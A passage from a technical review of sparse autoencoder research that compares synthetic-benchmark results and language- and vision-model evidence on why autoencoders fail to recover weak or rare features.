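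Features whose directions overlap, like the dog breeds mentioned earlier, can share a latent at a partial minimum even if their weights differ, but the latent's direction is still closer to the stronger feature. If the same two features had a cosine similarity of 0.5, the shared latent would have a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the stronger one.

The theory explains little about weak features that fire alongside others. A feature that never fires alone has a weight of zero, so it contributes nothing to the approximate loss. The approximation also requires features to be much sparser than they are in most experiments. If each of n features fires on a fraction 1/n of inputs, the paper's bound on the approximation error is already as large as the greatest squared error on any single input. SynthSAEBench, with an average of 34 active features, is far outside the range where the bound is useful.

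To test whether dead latents keep training from reaching better solutions, the paper trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Reinitialising the dead latents after 5,000 of the 30,000 steps led to a lower final loss. This suggests that those latents could still help reduce the loss, but it does not show that they learned weak features. The paper argues that resampling steers latents towards poorly reconstructed directions, and a weak feature contributes little to the reconstruction error.

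### Encoder or dictionary

A feature can fail to fire because of the encoder or because of the dictionary (the set of decoder directions). One way to tell which is responsible is to keep the dictionary and replace the encoder with a solver that computes the best activations for each input from scratch. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used FISTA, an iterative algorithm for the LASSO, as the solver.

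Their synthetic data had between 50 and 10,000 features, usually with 10 active per input and magnitudes between 0 and 1, compressed into fewer dimensions without added noise. They matched recovered features one-to-one with true features, then measured recovery by the correlation between recovered activations and true magnitudes. They also call this measure MCC, but it depends on the activations as well as the directions, unlike the MCC used so far.

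| Dictionary | Source of the activations | Typical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| True directions | FISTA | 0.95 or higher |
| Learned by a sparse autoencoder | Its own encoder | 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by a sparse autoencoder | FISTA | 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by classical dictionary learning | FISTA | 0.75–0.95, falling to about 0.3 with 10,000 features |

FISTA also worked on combinations of features absent from the training data when it used the true directions, with a correlation of at least 0.83, but with the autoencoder's directions it did little better than the encoder it replaced. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the main limit. Tuning λ did not remove this limit. With 5,000 features, the best setting raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some autoencoders, still far below the result with the true directions.

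TopK was an exception in the smaller problems. With 100 features, its decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA reached a correlation of about 0.87 using them. In another experiment of the same size, TopK autoencoders using their own encoders levelled off at 0.35–0.45, and about half of the latents they activated were wrong. The test conditions differed somewhat, but the encoder seems to have been a larger problem than the decoder.

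In the dictionary experiments on large problems, each feature appeared only about 10 times in training, because the autoencoders had 5,000 samples and 5,000 features, with 10 active at a time. Neither the autoencoders nor classical dictionary learning found the right directions, with typical cosines of 0.2 to 0.35. (One figure caption instead puts TopK above 0.9 at every size, which conflicts with the paper's text.) More data did not solve the problem for the autoencoders with 100 features, but it might with 5,000. All features also had the same range of magnitudes, so the experiment did not test whether weak ones are harder to recover.

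In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) argue the opposite, that a single linear layer is too simple. They replaced it with a five-step encoder. At each step, the latents that are already active adjust the readings of the others through a learned matrix, so the encoder can account for interference.

The test used noiseless data in 768 dimensions, with 4,096 directions and 40 directions active at a time. Both versions in the table allow negative activations and discourage overlap between directions that are active together. Agreement between two training runs is the number of latents active in both, divided by the number active in either. The separate solver plays the same role as FISTA.

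| Encoder | Squared error | Agreement, own encoder | Agreement, separate solver | Dictionary similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.913 | 0.933 |
| Five steps | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

With the one-step encoder, the two runs learned similar dictionaries but often activated different latents. A better solver removed most of the disagreement, so the encoder was the main limit in this case. However, the data contained no weak activations, because the active features were the 40 largest of 4,096 Gaussian values, so nearly all were above 2.5 standard deviations.

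The two sets of results are compatible, because the encoder also affects which dictionary training finds. Training turns a decoder direction towards a feature in proportion to the latent's activation, so if the encoder does not respond to a feature, the decoder does not learn it. Replacing the encoder after training can correct poor detection but cannot supply a direction that was never learned. Nelson and colleagues used the five-step encoder throughout training, and the dictionaries improved as well.

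The benefit did not carry over fully to real models. On Pythia-160m, the five-step encoder reduced the squared error from 0.179 to 0.148, but agreement between runs fell from 0.526 to 0.375 and dictionary similarity from 0.858 to 0.797. The vision model DINOv2 showed the same pattern. Nelson and colleagues infer that the remaining obstacle is optimisation, not the encoder's capacity. Limited width could also contribute. If many weak features would each reduce the loss by almost the same small amount, the last latents in two runs can learn different features while the runs reach nearly the same loss.

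## What synthetic experiments show about recovery

In synthetic data, researchers choose the features themselves, so they can check which ones an autoencoder has learned. The most direct test for weak features would add one direction to otherwise unchanged data, raise its magnitude from well below the noise to well above it, and score that direction alone. Three larger studies vary other quantities instead. Korznikov and colleagues vary how often features fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso vary how widely magnitudes are spread and, separately, how many dimensions the features share. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, vary how unevenly firings are divided among features, and how many features there are. (The synthetic tests described earlier changed sparsity, nesting or the overlap between directions.)

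These changes affect every feature at once, so the studies do not give a recovery curve for a single weak feature. The studies also start from different signal-to-noise ratios. The ratios in this table use the same rough estimate of superposition noise as before.

| | Korznikov and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 | 768 |
| True features | 3,200 | 16,384 | 3,072 to 12,288 |
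| Latents | 3,200 | 4,096 | As many as features |
| Active features per input | 20 | 34 | 60 |
| Typical s/σ | 2.2 | 4 to 5 | 3.5 |

### Rare features in a crowded space

Korznikov and colleagues built two data sets from random directions. In one, every feature fires on one input in 160. In the other, firing rates range from one input in 16 to one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

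When all features fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders also recovered almost none, although all three explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the gap to TopK's stricter rule, which requires exactly 20 latents on every input and so leaves fewer other solutions that training could reach.

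When features fired at unequal rates, TopK recovered 43% of them and the other architectures 7–9%. Both these results and the equal-rate results make sense if each architecture learns only features that fire above some minimum rate. If recovery depended strictly on frequency, that minimum would be about one in 1,100 inputs for TopK and one in 32 to 39 for the others. The equal-rate features fired on one in 160 inputs, which is between these limits, so TopK should have learned all of them and the others none, and this is almost exactly what happened.

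This account is only approximate. Matryoshka autoencoders learned some moderately frequent features and missed some of the most frequent ones. Rare features also compete with much more frequent ones in the unequal-rate data, but not in the equal-rate data.

The reconstruction loss barely penalizes an autoencoder for missing the rarest features because, by the same calculation, the least frequent 57% of features account for only about 1.4% of all firings. More surprisingly, TopK's reconstructions were no better than the others'. The most frequent 43% of features account for about 99% of firings and the most frequent 8% for about 55%, yet explained variance was about 71% in both cases.

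A likely reason is that TopK learned the directions but could not reliably detect the firings. Suppose an encoder reads exactly along the true directions in the equal-rate data and keeps the 20 largest readings. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.2, it would catch only about a third of the true firings, and about two thirds of the firings it reported would be false. Korznikov and colleagues scored only the directions, so their results do not test this explanation.

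### Does TopK's advantage hold elsewhere?

TopK and BatchTopK sometimes differ less than this. Choi and colleagues trained both on 3,072 equally frequent features in 768 dimensions, and each reached an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true directions. With 6,144 features, the averages were 0.81 for TopK and 0.76 for BatchTopK.

Features are far more crowded in Korznikov and colleagues' data than in Choi and colleagues' smaller data set. If a LASSO solver already knew every true direction, a typical input in the equal-rate Korznikov data would have about 74 absent features that violate the irrepresentability condition described earlier, compared with only about one in the Choi data. The two architectures may therefore perform equally well on easier data and differ only when the features are very crowded.

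Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four architectures on SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated and hierarchical. TopK again ranked first by average best cosine similarity.

| Architecture | 20 active latents | 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Even so, they conclude that TopK's advantage is an artifact of simplified data, because on a real language model, TopK autoencoders with partly random, frozen weights scored about as well as fully trained ones. But those scores do not measure whether the latents match the model's true features, which nobody knows. TopK may therefore have an advantage in real models even though these scores cannot confirm it.

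### Results on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five architectures, not including plain TopK, with between 15 and 45 active latents per input. Matryoshka autoencoders had the highest MCC and F1 despite poor explained variance. Their loss requires the first 128 latents to reconstruct the input on their own, and likewise the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. This encourages the early latents to represent common, general features. Matching pursuit autoencoders, described below, had the highest explained variance but poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU fell in between, and their F1 scores were almost the same at 20 and 25 active latents.

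Allowing more active latents raised recall and lowered precision, as the detection calculation predicts. The supervised classifiers mentioned earlier largely avoided this trade-off, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968.

Matryoshka autoencoders came first here but last in Korznikov and colleagues' runs on the same benchmark, which used different settings and slightly different scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka autoencoders with few active latents had many latents that almost never fired. They reduced this problem with an auxiliary loss that gives inactive latents a separate training signal for each nested set. With the standard auxiliary loss, their Matryoshka autoencoders did worse, especially when few latents could be active. Differences in training may therefore explain much of the disagreement, and the rankings partly reflect how carefully each group tuned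 each design.

The benchmark may also favour Matryoshka autoencoders, because 10,880 of its 16,384 features belong to hierarchies. In Choi and colleagues' data, which have no hierarchy, Matryoshka autoencoders did worse than BatchTopK in every setting reported below.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed several other properties of the data, and the ranking stayed broadly the same. Stronger correlations between features raised explained variance for most architectures and slightly lowered F1, as expected if latents mix correlated features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also lowered all the firing rates together, but this does not isolate the effect of rarity, because they halved the number of active latents to match. Superposition noise also falls, since half as many features are active at once when each fires half as often.

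### What happens when magnitudes vary more

In the experiment closest to varying feature strength, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave every feature's magnitude the same standard deviation and raised it from 0.5 to 10. As the standard deviation grew, MCC rose and F1 fell. Explained variance also fell when the standard deviation was high.

A rough calculation for features with a mean magnitude of 4.5 shows how directions can become easier to learn while firings become harder to detect. At the largest spread, about a third of the drawn magnitudes are negative, and the benchmark sets them to zero. The table covers the remaining firings.

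| | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition noise σ | 0.95 | 2.1 |
| Strongest 1% of firings | Above 6σ | Above 14σ |
| Firings weaker than 2σ | Almost none | 24% |

The noise roughly doubles because other features now fire more strongly too. But the strongest firings grow even more, and they contribute most to learning a direction, according to the earlier gradient calculation. About a quarter of the firings are now so weak that noise often hides them, which lowers recall, or lowers precision if the threshold is lower.

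At large spreads, standard L1 autoencoders had the highest MCC of the five designs. This is surprising because the L1 penalty causes shrinkage, and L1 autoencoders scored poorly on every measure when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested a deeper hierarchy. They say they do not know the reason.

One possible reason is that shrinkage matters less when a few firings are very strong. With λ = 1, a firing of magnitude 29 loses only about 3% of its size. The penalty also pushes harder toward a single aligned latent when firings are strong, because splitting a strong firing across several latents adds more to the total activation. Neither effect would help detect weak firings, which fits the fall in F1. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the result could also come from how the L1 autoencoders were trained.

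### How matching pursuit fits noise

A matching pursuit autoencoder selects latents one at a time instead of using a separate encoder. At each step, it picks the latent whose direction best fits what remains of the input, then subtracts that latent's contribution. It stops after a fixed number of steps. In principle, this should help with weak features, because removing the strong ones first also removes the interference they cause.

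Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by varying the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256, with 25 active latents per input. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to varying the signal-to-noise ratio. By the earlier noise estimate, a feature of magnitude 4.5 has a ratio of about 6.3 with 1,536 dimensions and 2.6 with 256. However, the ratio changes for every feature at once. The number of coordinates in each direction also changes, as does the amount of training data, which they scaled with the autoencoder's size.

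As the space narrowed and noise increased, explained variance fell for every architecture except matching pursuit, which reconstructed the activations more accurately while its MCC and F1 fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that matching pursuit was fitting superposition noise.

This is plausible because random directions overlap more in a space with fewer dimensions. The best match among 4,096 random directions removes about 0.9% of a random vector's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, but about 5% in 256. In the smaller space, some latent nearly always fits part of what remains to be reconstructed, even when the feature it represents is absent. Matching pursuit recalculates the remainder after each choice, so it can keep adding latents to reduce the error.

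They suggest that more powerful encoders may overfit in general, which would help explain why simple linear encoders are hard to beat. Choi and colleagues' results only partly support this. In their equal-rate data, matching pursuit reached an average cosine of 0.99, matching or beating every single-pass autoencoder they tested. Width may partly explain why the results differ. Choi and colleagues' autoencoders had one latent per feature, whereas at least three quarters of the features in SynthSAEBench have no latent of their own. Once the strong features are removed there, the remainder consists largely of features that the autoencoder can only represent with the wrong latents.

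### Frequency imbalance

Choi and colleagues ranked features from most to least frequent and made each feature's firing rate proportional to 1/rank^β. With β = 0, all features fire equally often, and larger values make the rates more unequal. The features fire independently, have magnitudes near 1 and contain no added noise. Each autoencoder trained for five passes over a million inputs.

The paper's own method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with FISTA, the iterative solver introduced earlier. It then recalculates the active latents' magnitudes without the L1 penalty and discourages overlap between directions that are active together. iSAE is a version of Nelson and colleagues' design with a single-step encoder. It allows negative activations and penalises overlap. The table gives the average cosine after one-to-one matching, first for 3,072 features and then for 6,144. This measure is essentially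 the MCC used so far.

| Method | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.37 | 0.33 / 0.16 |
| TopK | 0.98 / 0.81 | 0.94 / 0.80 | 0.89 / 0.70 | 0.75 / 0.55 |
| BatchTopK | 0.98 / 0.76 | 0.93 / 0.76 | 0.84 / 0.59 | 0.74 / 0.53 |
| Matryoshka | 0.82 / 0.35 | 0.78 / 0.57 | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.70 / 0.43 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.20 / 0.19 |
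| iSAE | 0.86 / 0.19 | 0.74 / 0.39 | 0.69 / 0.39 | 0.71 / 0.41 |
| ConSDL | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

No single-pass design was best in every setting. L1 autoencoders did at least as well as TopK when rates were equal, and much better with 6,144 features, but they failed when rates were very unequal. TopK's performance declined more gradually.

The failures at β = 1 involve more than missed rare features. L1 and matching pursuit had negative explained variance there, so their reconstructions were worse than always returning the mean. The formula would also give the six most frequent features firing rates above 1, so Choi and colleagues cap them at 1, and those features fire on every input. The rarest of the 3,072 features still fires on about 0.23% of inputs, far more often than the rarest in Korznikov and colleagues' data. Poor handling of the constantly active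 features may therefore have contributed to the failures.

The scores also average over all features, so they do not show directly which ones an autoencoder missed. An average cosine of 0.55 could mean that the autoencoder learned about half the features perfectly and matched the rest only by chance (a cosine of about 0.14 in 768 dimensions), or that it learned every feature poorly.

Increasing the number of features from 3,072 to 12,288 makes each one rarer. With 60 active per input and all features equally frequent, each fires about 4,900 times in the training set instead of about 19,500. Over the same range, TopK's average cosine fell from 0.98 to 0.18, barely above chance, and L1's fell from 0.98 to 0.37. These drops therefore reflect both rarer features and a larger dictionary.

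With 12,288 features, TopK's score rose from 0.18 when the features fired at equal rates (β = 0) to 0.36 when the rates were unequal (β = 1). Every feature may be too rare to learn when rates are equal, but unequal rates let at least the common ones fire often enough. The higher average score does not mean that the rare features benefited.

### Directions or firings

Choi and colleagues also kept each trained dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues had done. The table shows the correlation between recovered activations and true magnitudes when all features were equally frequent.

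| Autoencoder | Features | Average cosine of directions | Own encoder | FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| L1 | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When the directions were nearly right, the encoder caused most of the remaining errors and a better solver removed many of them, but the solver hardly helped when the directions were wrong. This supports the earlier conclusion that Barin-Pacela's and Nelson's results are compatible, because whether the encoder or the directions fail depends on how hard the directions are to learn.

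In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' larger experiments, autoencoders with 5,000 features learned poor directions from 5,000 samples. Choi and colleagues used 200 times as many samples, and their L1 autoencoders learned 6,144 equally frequent features almost perfectly. More data probably helps a great deal when there are thousands of features to learn, though the two data sets also differ in other ways.

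ConSDL recovered nearly all the directions from the same million inputs, so the data contained enough information about the rarer features and do not alone explain the other methods' remaining failures. But the conditions suit ConSDL well, because the features are exactly linear, there is no noise and the number of latents is exactly right. The comparison also leaves out its closest competitor, Barin-Pacela and colleagues' dictionary-learning method, because Choi and colleagues could not get it to train stably.

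Researchers cannot compare the directions learned from a real model with the true features, so they often check whether separate training runs learn the same directions. Across Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests, this agreement was strongly correlated with true recovery (0.90 for directions). But when matching pursuit was used with 6,144 features and β = 1, the runs had an average cosine of 0.61 with each other and only 0.19 with the true features. About a quarter of the latents were near-duplicates, so the runs seem to have repeated the same mistakes. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of recovery unless the latents are also distinct from one another.

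### What limits the comparison

The percentage of features recovered and the average cosine can give very different impressions of the same result. In Korznikov and colleagues' equal-rate data, BatchTopK recovered 0.1% of features at the 0.8 threshold. Chance alone would still give it an average cosine of at least about a third.

TopK's reported average cosine of 0.83 on SynthSAEBench is too high to be an average over all 16,384 features if the autoencoder has only 4,096 latents. If each latent mixed four perpendicular features equally, it would have a cosine of 0.5 with each, so the average could reach about 0.5 but not much more. The score must therefore either come from a much wider autoencoder or be an average over latents, which leaves out features that have no latent.

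When an autoencoder has as many latents as there are features, any missing feature is a failure of the encoder or of training. On SynthSAEBench, there are so many more features than latents that even a perfect autoencoder would leave most of them out, so a feature's absence alone isn't evidence that it was too weak to learn.

The amount of training also differs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 200 million samples in about 195,000 updates, whereas Choi and colleagues made about 39,000 updates on a million inputs, seeing each one five times. Korznikov and colleagues do not state how long they trained on their synthetic data. This omission matters most for their rarest features, which fire about three times in a million inputs. An autoencoder that saw only a few million inputs would have had almost no chance to learn them, whatever its architecture.

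Tuning may also favour some methods over others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted λ automatically during training until the L1 autoencoders reached a chosen L0. Choi and colleagues tried 60, 90 and 120 active latents for TopK and similar designs, and reported the best result for each data set. They also chose λ separately for each data set. With 3,072 features, at most 60 were active on average, but their L1 autoencoders still used between 67 and 120 latents per input. On real activations, researchers can't choose a setting by checking it against the true features.

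All three studies also assume that every feature is a single direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that failures on such data must come from the autoencoders, because the data is built to satisfy that assumption. This is right for the synthetic data, but it does not show how much of the failure on real models comes from the autoencoders.

Korznikov and colleagues' data are probably more crowded than a language model's activations, which makes it doubtful that more realistic data would only be harder, as they argue. The nearest neighbours in their data have a cosine of roughly a third. Random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would be that crowded only if there were more than 10⁵⁰ of them. In SynthSAEBench, the overlap between nearest neighbours is about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate matches a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. A weak feature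 in real activations would probably face much less crowding than in Korznikov and colleagues' data, though real activations may be harder in other ways, such as correlation and hierarchy.

With those differences in mind, the main results compare as follows.

| Study | Quantity varied | Architectures | Recovery criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | None (all features fire on one input in 160) | TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Cosine above 0.8 | TopK 99.9%, the others almost none |
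| Korznikov and colleagues | Firing rate across features, from one in 16 to one in 316,000 | The same four | Cosine above 0.8 | TopK 43%, the others 7–9%, mostly the most frequent features |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Standard deviation of magnitudes, 0.5 to 10 | L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, matching pursuit | MCC and F1 | MCC rises and F1 falls, and L1 has the highest MCC at large spreads |
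| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Dimensions, 1,536 down to 256 | The same five | MCC, F1 and explained variance | Explained variance falls except for matching pursuit, whose MCC and F1 fall instead |
| Choi and colleagues | Inequality of firing rates, β from 0 to 1, with 3,072 features | L1, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, matching pursuit, iSAE, ConSDL | Average cosine after matching | L1 falls from 0.98 to 0.33, TopK from 0.98 to 0.75, ConSDL from 1.00 to 0.94 |
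| Choi and colleagues | Number of equally frequent features, 3,072 to 12,288 | L1 and TopK | Average cosine after matching | L1 falls from 0.98 to 0.37, TopK from 0.98 to 0.18 |

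## Evidence from language and vision models

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so it is hard to tell from an autoencoder alone why it has no latent for a concept. The feature may have been too weak to learn, the model might not represent the concept at all, or it might represent the concept in a form that no single direction captures, such as a curve.

Models trained on board games come closest to letting researchers check latents against known features, because the moves determine what is on the board. In a study that Shi and colleagues summarise, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on a network that had learned from transcripts of chess games. They scored how well single latents identified properties of the board, and the best autoencoders reached 0.48. Linear probes on the same activations reached 0.98, so the network represented those properties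 linearly. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled all the latents with high precision for a property, the autoencoders scored 0.85 on a related measure, so much of the information was still there but spread over several latents.

They also tested 15 concepts from chess strategy. The six concepts on which probes had an F1 below 0.95 were also the six on which the autoencoders did worst. This would make sense if autoencoders do worst on weak features, but probes also do badly on concepts that the network represents nonlinearly or hardly at all. The summary doesn't report how strong the features were.

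### One direction with most of the variance

Delisle and Tan studied ten language models with massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. In the middle layers, these put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component. If this component holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share outside the component ≈ unexplained share of the total / (1 − w)

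For Qwen-2.5-7B, 1/(1 − w) is about 890, which is why the autoencoder from the first section could explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance not included in w unexplained. Such an autoencoder could miss many weak features with almost no effect on its overall score.

The dominant direction did not necessarily cause the autoencoder to miss them. In the earlier calculation, a latent lowers the loss by ½p(s − λ)², which depends on the feature's own magnitude and not on its share of the total variance, so adding a strong perpendicular direction doesn't change it. By the end of training, less than 0.3% of the reconstruction error in Delisle and Tan's autoencoders lay along the dominant direction.

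The dominant direction can use up most of a token's active latents, leaving few for other features. These were TopK autoencoders with 64 active latents per token. In three of the models, at tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 pointed partly along the dominant direction. To prevent this, Delisle and Tan used what they call a bypass. They subtracted the component along that direction from every activation, trained the autoencoder on what was left, and added the component back to the reconstruction.

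The bypass reduced the error outside the component by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 33% of the variance to about 22%. In the other models they tested, the reduction was only 0.8–4.9%. So the dominant direction explains a substantial part of the missing variance in one model and very little in the rest. (The bypass also gets one extra number per token. When Delisle and Tan removed one latent to compensate, Qwen kept 99.4% of the improvement and three other models kept 68–80%.)

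### Agreement between runs

The bypass had a much larger effect on whether separate training runs shared the most important latents. Delisle and Tan measured a latent's importance by how much the language model's predictions worsened when they set that latent to zero. They counted a latent as shared if another run had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

| | Standard | Bypass |
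|---|---|---|
| 50 most important latents shared, affected models | 4–39.5% | 73–99.5% |
| 50 most important latents shared, Gemma 2 2B | 87% | 93.5% |
| 50 most important latents shared, Gemma 2 9B | 92% | 94.5% |

Without the bypass, each run rebuilt the dominant direction from its own set of 38 to 106 partly aligned latents, whose other components cancelled out. Zeroing one of these latents broke the cancellation, which made the latent look important. In four models, removing only the part of a top latent's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction caused 88–100% of the damage.

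An L1 penalty, which favours a single aligned latent, almost eliminated the disagreement. Standard L1 autoencoders shared 95–100% of their top 50 latents in every model tested. When Delisle and Tan added the penalty to a TopK autoencoder for GPT-2, the share rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. So although the penalty shrinks weak features, it can make autoencoders represent a strong feature more consistently.

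The bypass helped ordinary latents much less. Across the whole dictionary, the share of latents that recurred in another run stayed between 44% and 68%. This may be because many weak features compete for the last latents, but Delisle and Tan did not measure the strength of individual features. They also trained classifiers on 20 latents to detect sentiment, emotion and news topics. In every model, the bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point, which is little evidence that it recovered features useful for these tasks.

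Many public autoencoders avoid most of the scoring problem. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, the unexplained share outside the dominant component was typically 2–5% larger than the total unexplained share, partly because of how their developers normalised the activations. For Gemma Scope 2, it was about twice the total unexplained share. The problem also depends on the layer. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the first component held only 11% of the variance, and runs already shared 96% of their top latents.

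The same pattern appears in DINOv2, a vision model. The first component held 96.2% of the variance in the activations for image patches. An autoencoder left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34.3% of the variance outside that component. The bypass lowered the 34.3% only to 33.3%, so the dominant direction caused little of the missing variance, although it made the loss hard to see in the total score.

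### What the reconstruction error contains

Weak features that an autoencoder misses should be in its reconstruction error, x − x̂. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed this error for public autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the error and tested it on new activations. If an autoencoder misses a feature that barely overlaps with the others, a linear map should be able to recover the feature from the activation and predict its contribution to the error.

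Depending on the autoencoder, the map explained 15–72% of the variance in the error, averaged over coordinates. Shrinkage was not the main reason the map could predict the error. The public Gemma reconstructions were about 10% too short, but pure shrinkage would give a cosine similarity of 1 between the predicted error and the activation. The measured similarity was only about 0.5.

Wider autoencoders had less of this linearly predictable error. In the middle layers, at a fixed sparsity, the rest of the error stayed roughly constant as width increased. Engels and colleagues infer that the linear part contains most of the features that wider autoencoders learn, and that the nonlinear remainder contains few. They also trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the remainder, and its latents were about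 5 percentage points more interpretable. Both differences are small but in the expected direction.

The split is less informative about weak features, because a linear map can't apply a threshold. Suppose an autoencoder misses one feature and reconstructs everything else perfectly. If the rest of the activation acts as noise with variance σ² in every direction, the best linear prediction explains a share

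ℓ/(1 + ℓ), where ℓ = p(1−p)s²/σ²

of the missing feature's variance. For the rare and faint features from the first section, ℓ is about 0.1, so this share is only 9%. The rare feature is easy to detect when it fires, but 91% of its variance would still count as nonlinear error. The remainder could therefore contain many ordinary features that are rare or faint. Wider autoencoders might leave it almost unchanged because they first learn the stronger features that are still missing.

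Engels and colleagues also replaced the encoder with an iterative solver that used the same number of active latents. This reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3–5% and hardly changed its nonlinear part. So in these autoencoders, choosing better activations for the existing dictionary would not recover most of the unexplained variance.

Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part. But the study did not measure how strong the individual missing features were, so it does not show how much of the error comes from weak ones.

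### Latents for reasoning

A latent can also appear to represent a concept but respond to something simpler. Ma and colleagues tested whether this happens with reasoning, the case that motivated their theory about cues. They used six language models from the Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek families, in 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. For each combination, they compared worked solutions and other reasoning text with ordinary web text, and chose the 100 latents whose peak activations differed most between the two.

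They then inserted into the web text a few of the tokens or short phrases that most strongly activated each latent. This raised the activation of 45–90% of the candidates by at least 0.2 standard deviations (a small effect), depending on the combination. In the main experiments, it raised the activation of 23–66% of candidates by at least 0.8 standard deviations (a large effect).

Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the candidates that did not respond to inserted tokens, with up to 20 from each combination. The language model Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each latent detected. It then wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate the latent and paraphrased reasoning text in ways meant to keep it inactive. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of textbook explanations.

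These criteria are strict. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and latents for ordinary concepts also produce false positives and false negatives. The result of 0 out of 248 would be easier to interpret alongside results from the same test on latents for a concept such as French text. Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the candidates in one model. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult four-choice science questions, fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. The lowest score is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the intervention probably disrupted the model's answers in general.

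The experiments show that many apparent reasoning latents respond to wording, but not that a weak reasoning feature is missing. Ma and colleagues did not measure feature strength, and they started from latents that already distinguished the two kinds of text, which excluded any feature without a latent. They accept that reasoning could be spread over many latents or represented nonlinearly. The cue theory is one possible explanation for their results.

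### Latents compared with probes

Comparisons with probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations, give more direct evidence that autoencoders lose information. Peng and colleagues summarise two large comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, to train classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and on the latents of an autoencoder for the same model. On average, the classifiers trained on latents did worse, including when labelled data were scarce, one class was rare, or labels contained errors. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B. Four simpler methods, including a classifier trained on the activations, did better than the autoencoder.

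Kantamneni's tests with scarce data and rare classes changed the examples available to the classifier, not how often or how strongly a feature fired while the autoencoder was training, so they were not tests of weak features. Neither comparison, as summarised, relates the gap to feature strength. Splitting, absorption and shrinkage could also contribute to the gap.

In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on AlphaEarth embeddings, which are derived from satellite images and describe each 10-metre pixel of the Earth's land surface with 64 numbers. For each kind of land cover, they chose the most specific latent and the most specific of the 64 original dimensions. They scored both by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random pixel of that kind above a random pixel of any other kind. The latents averaged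 0.75 and the original dimensions 0.84, even though no one had trained those dimensions as detectors. Sparsity itself can explain much of this gap.

A latent that is either on or off has an AUROC of 0.5 plus half the difference between its firing rates inside and outside the category. To score 0.75, its firing rate must therefore be about 50 percentage points higher inside the category than outside. This is difficult when the autoencoder activates only 16 of 1,024 latents per pixel, because the average latent then fires on 1.6% of pixels. A broad category such as cropland may be strongly represented but divided among many latents. Benson and colleagues found that the leading latents were essentially pieces of the strongest principal components, each covering one region of the world. This fits the earlier calculation that a second latent for a strong feature can lower the loss more than a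 first latent for a weak one.

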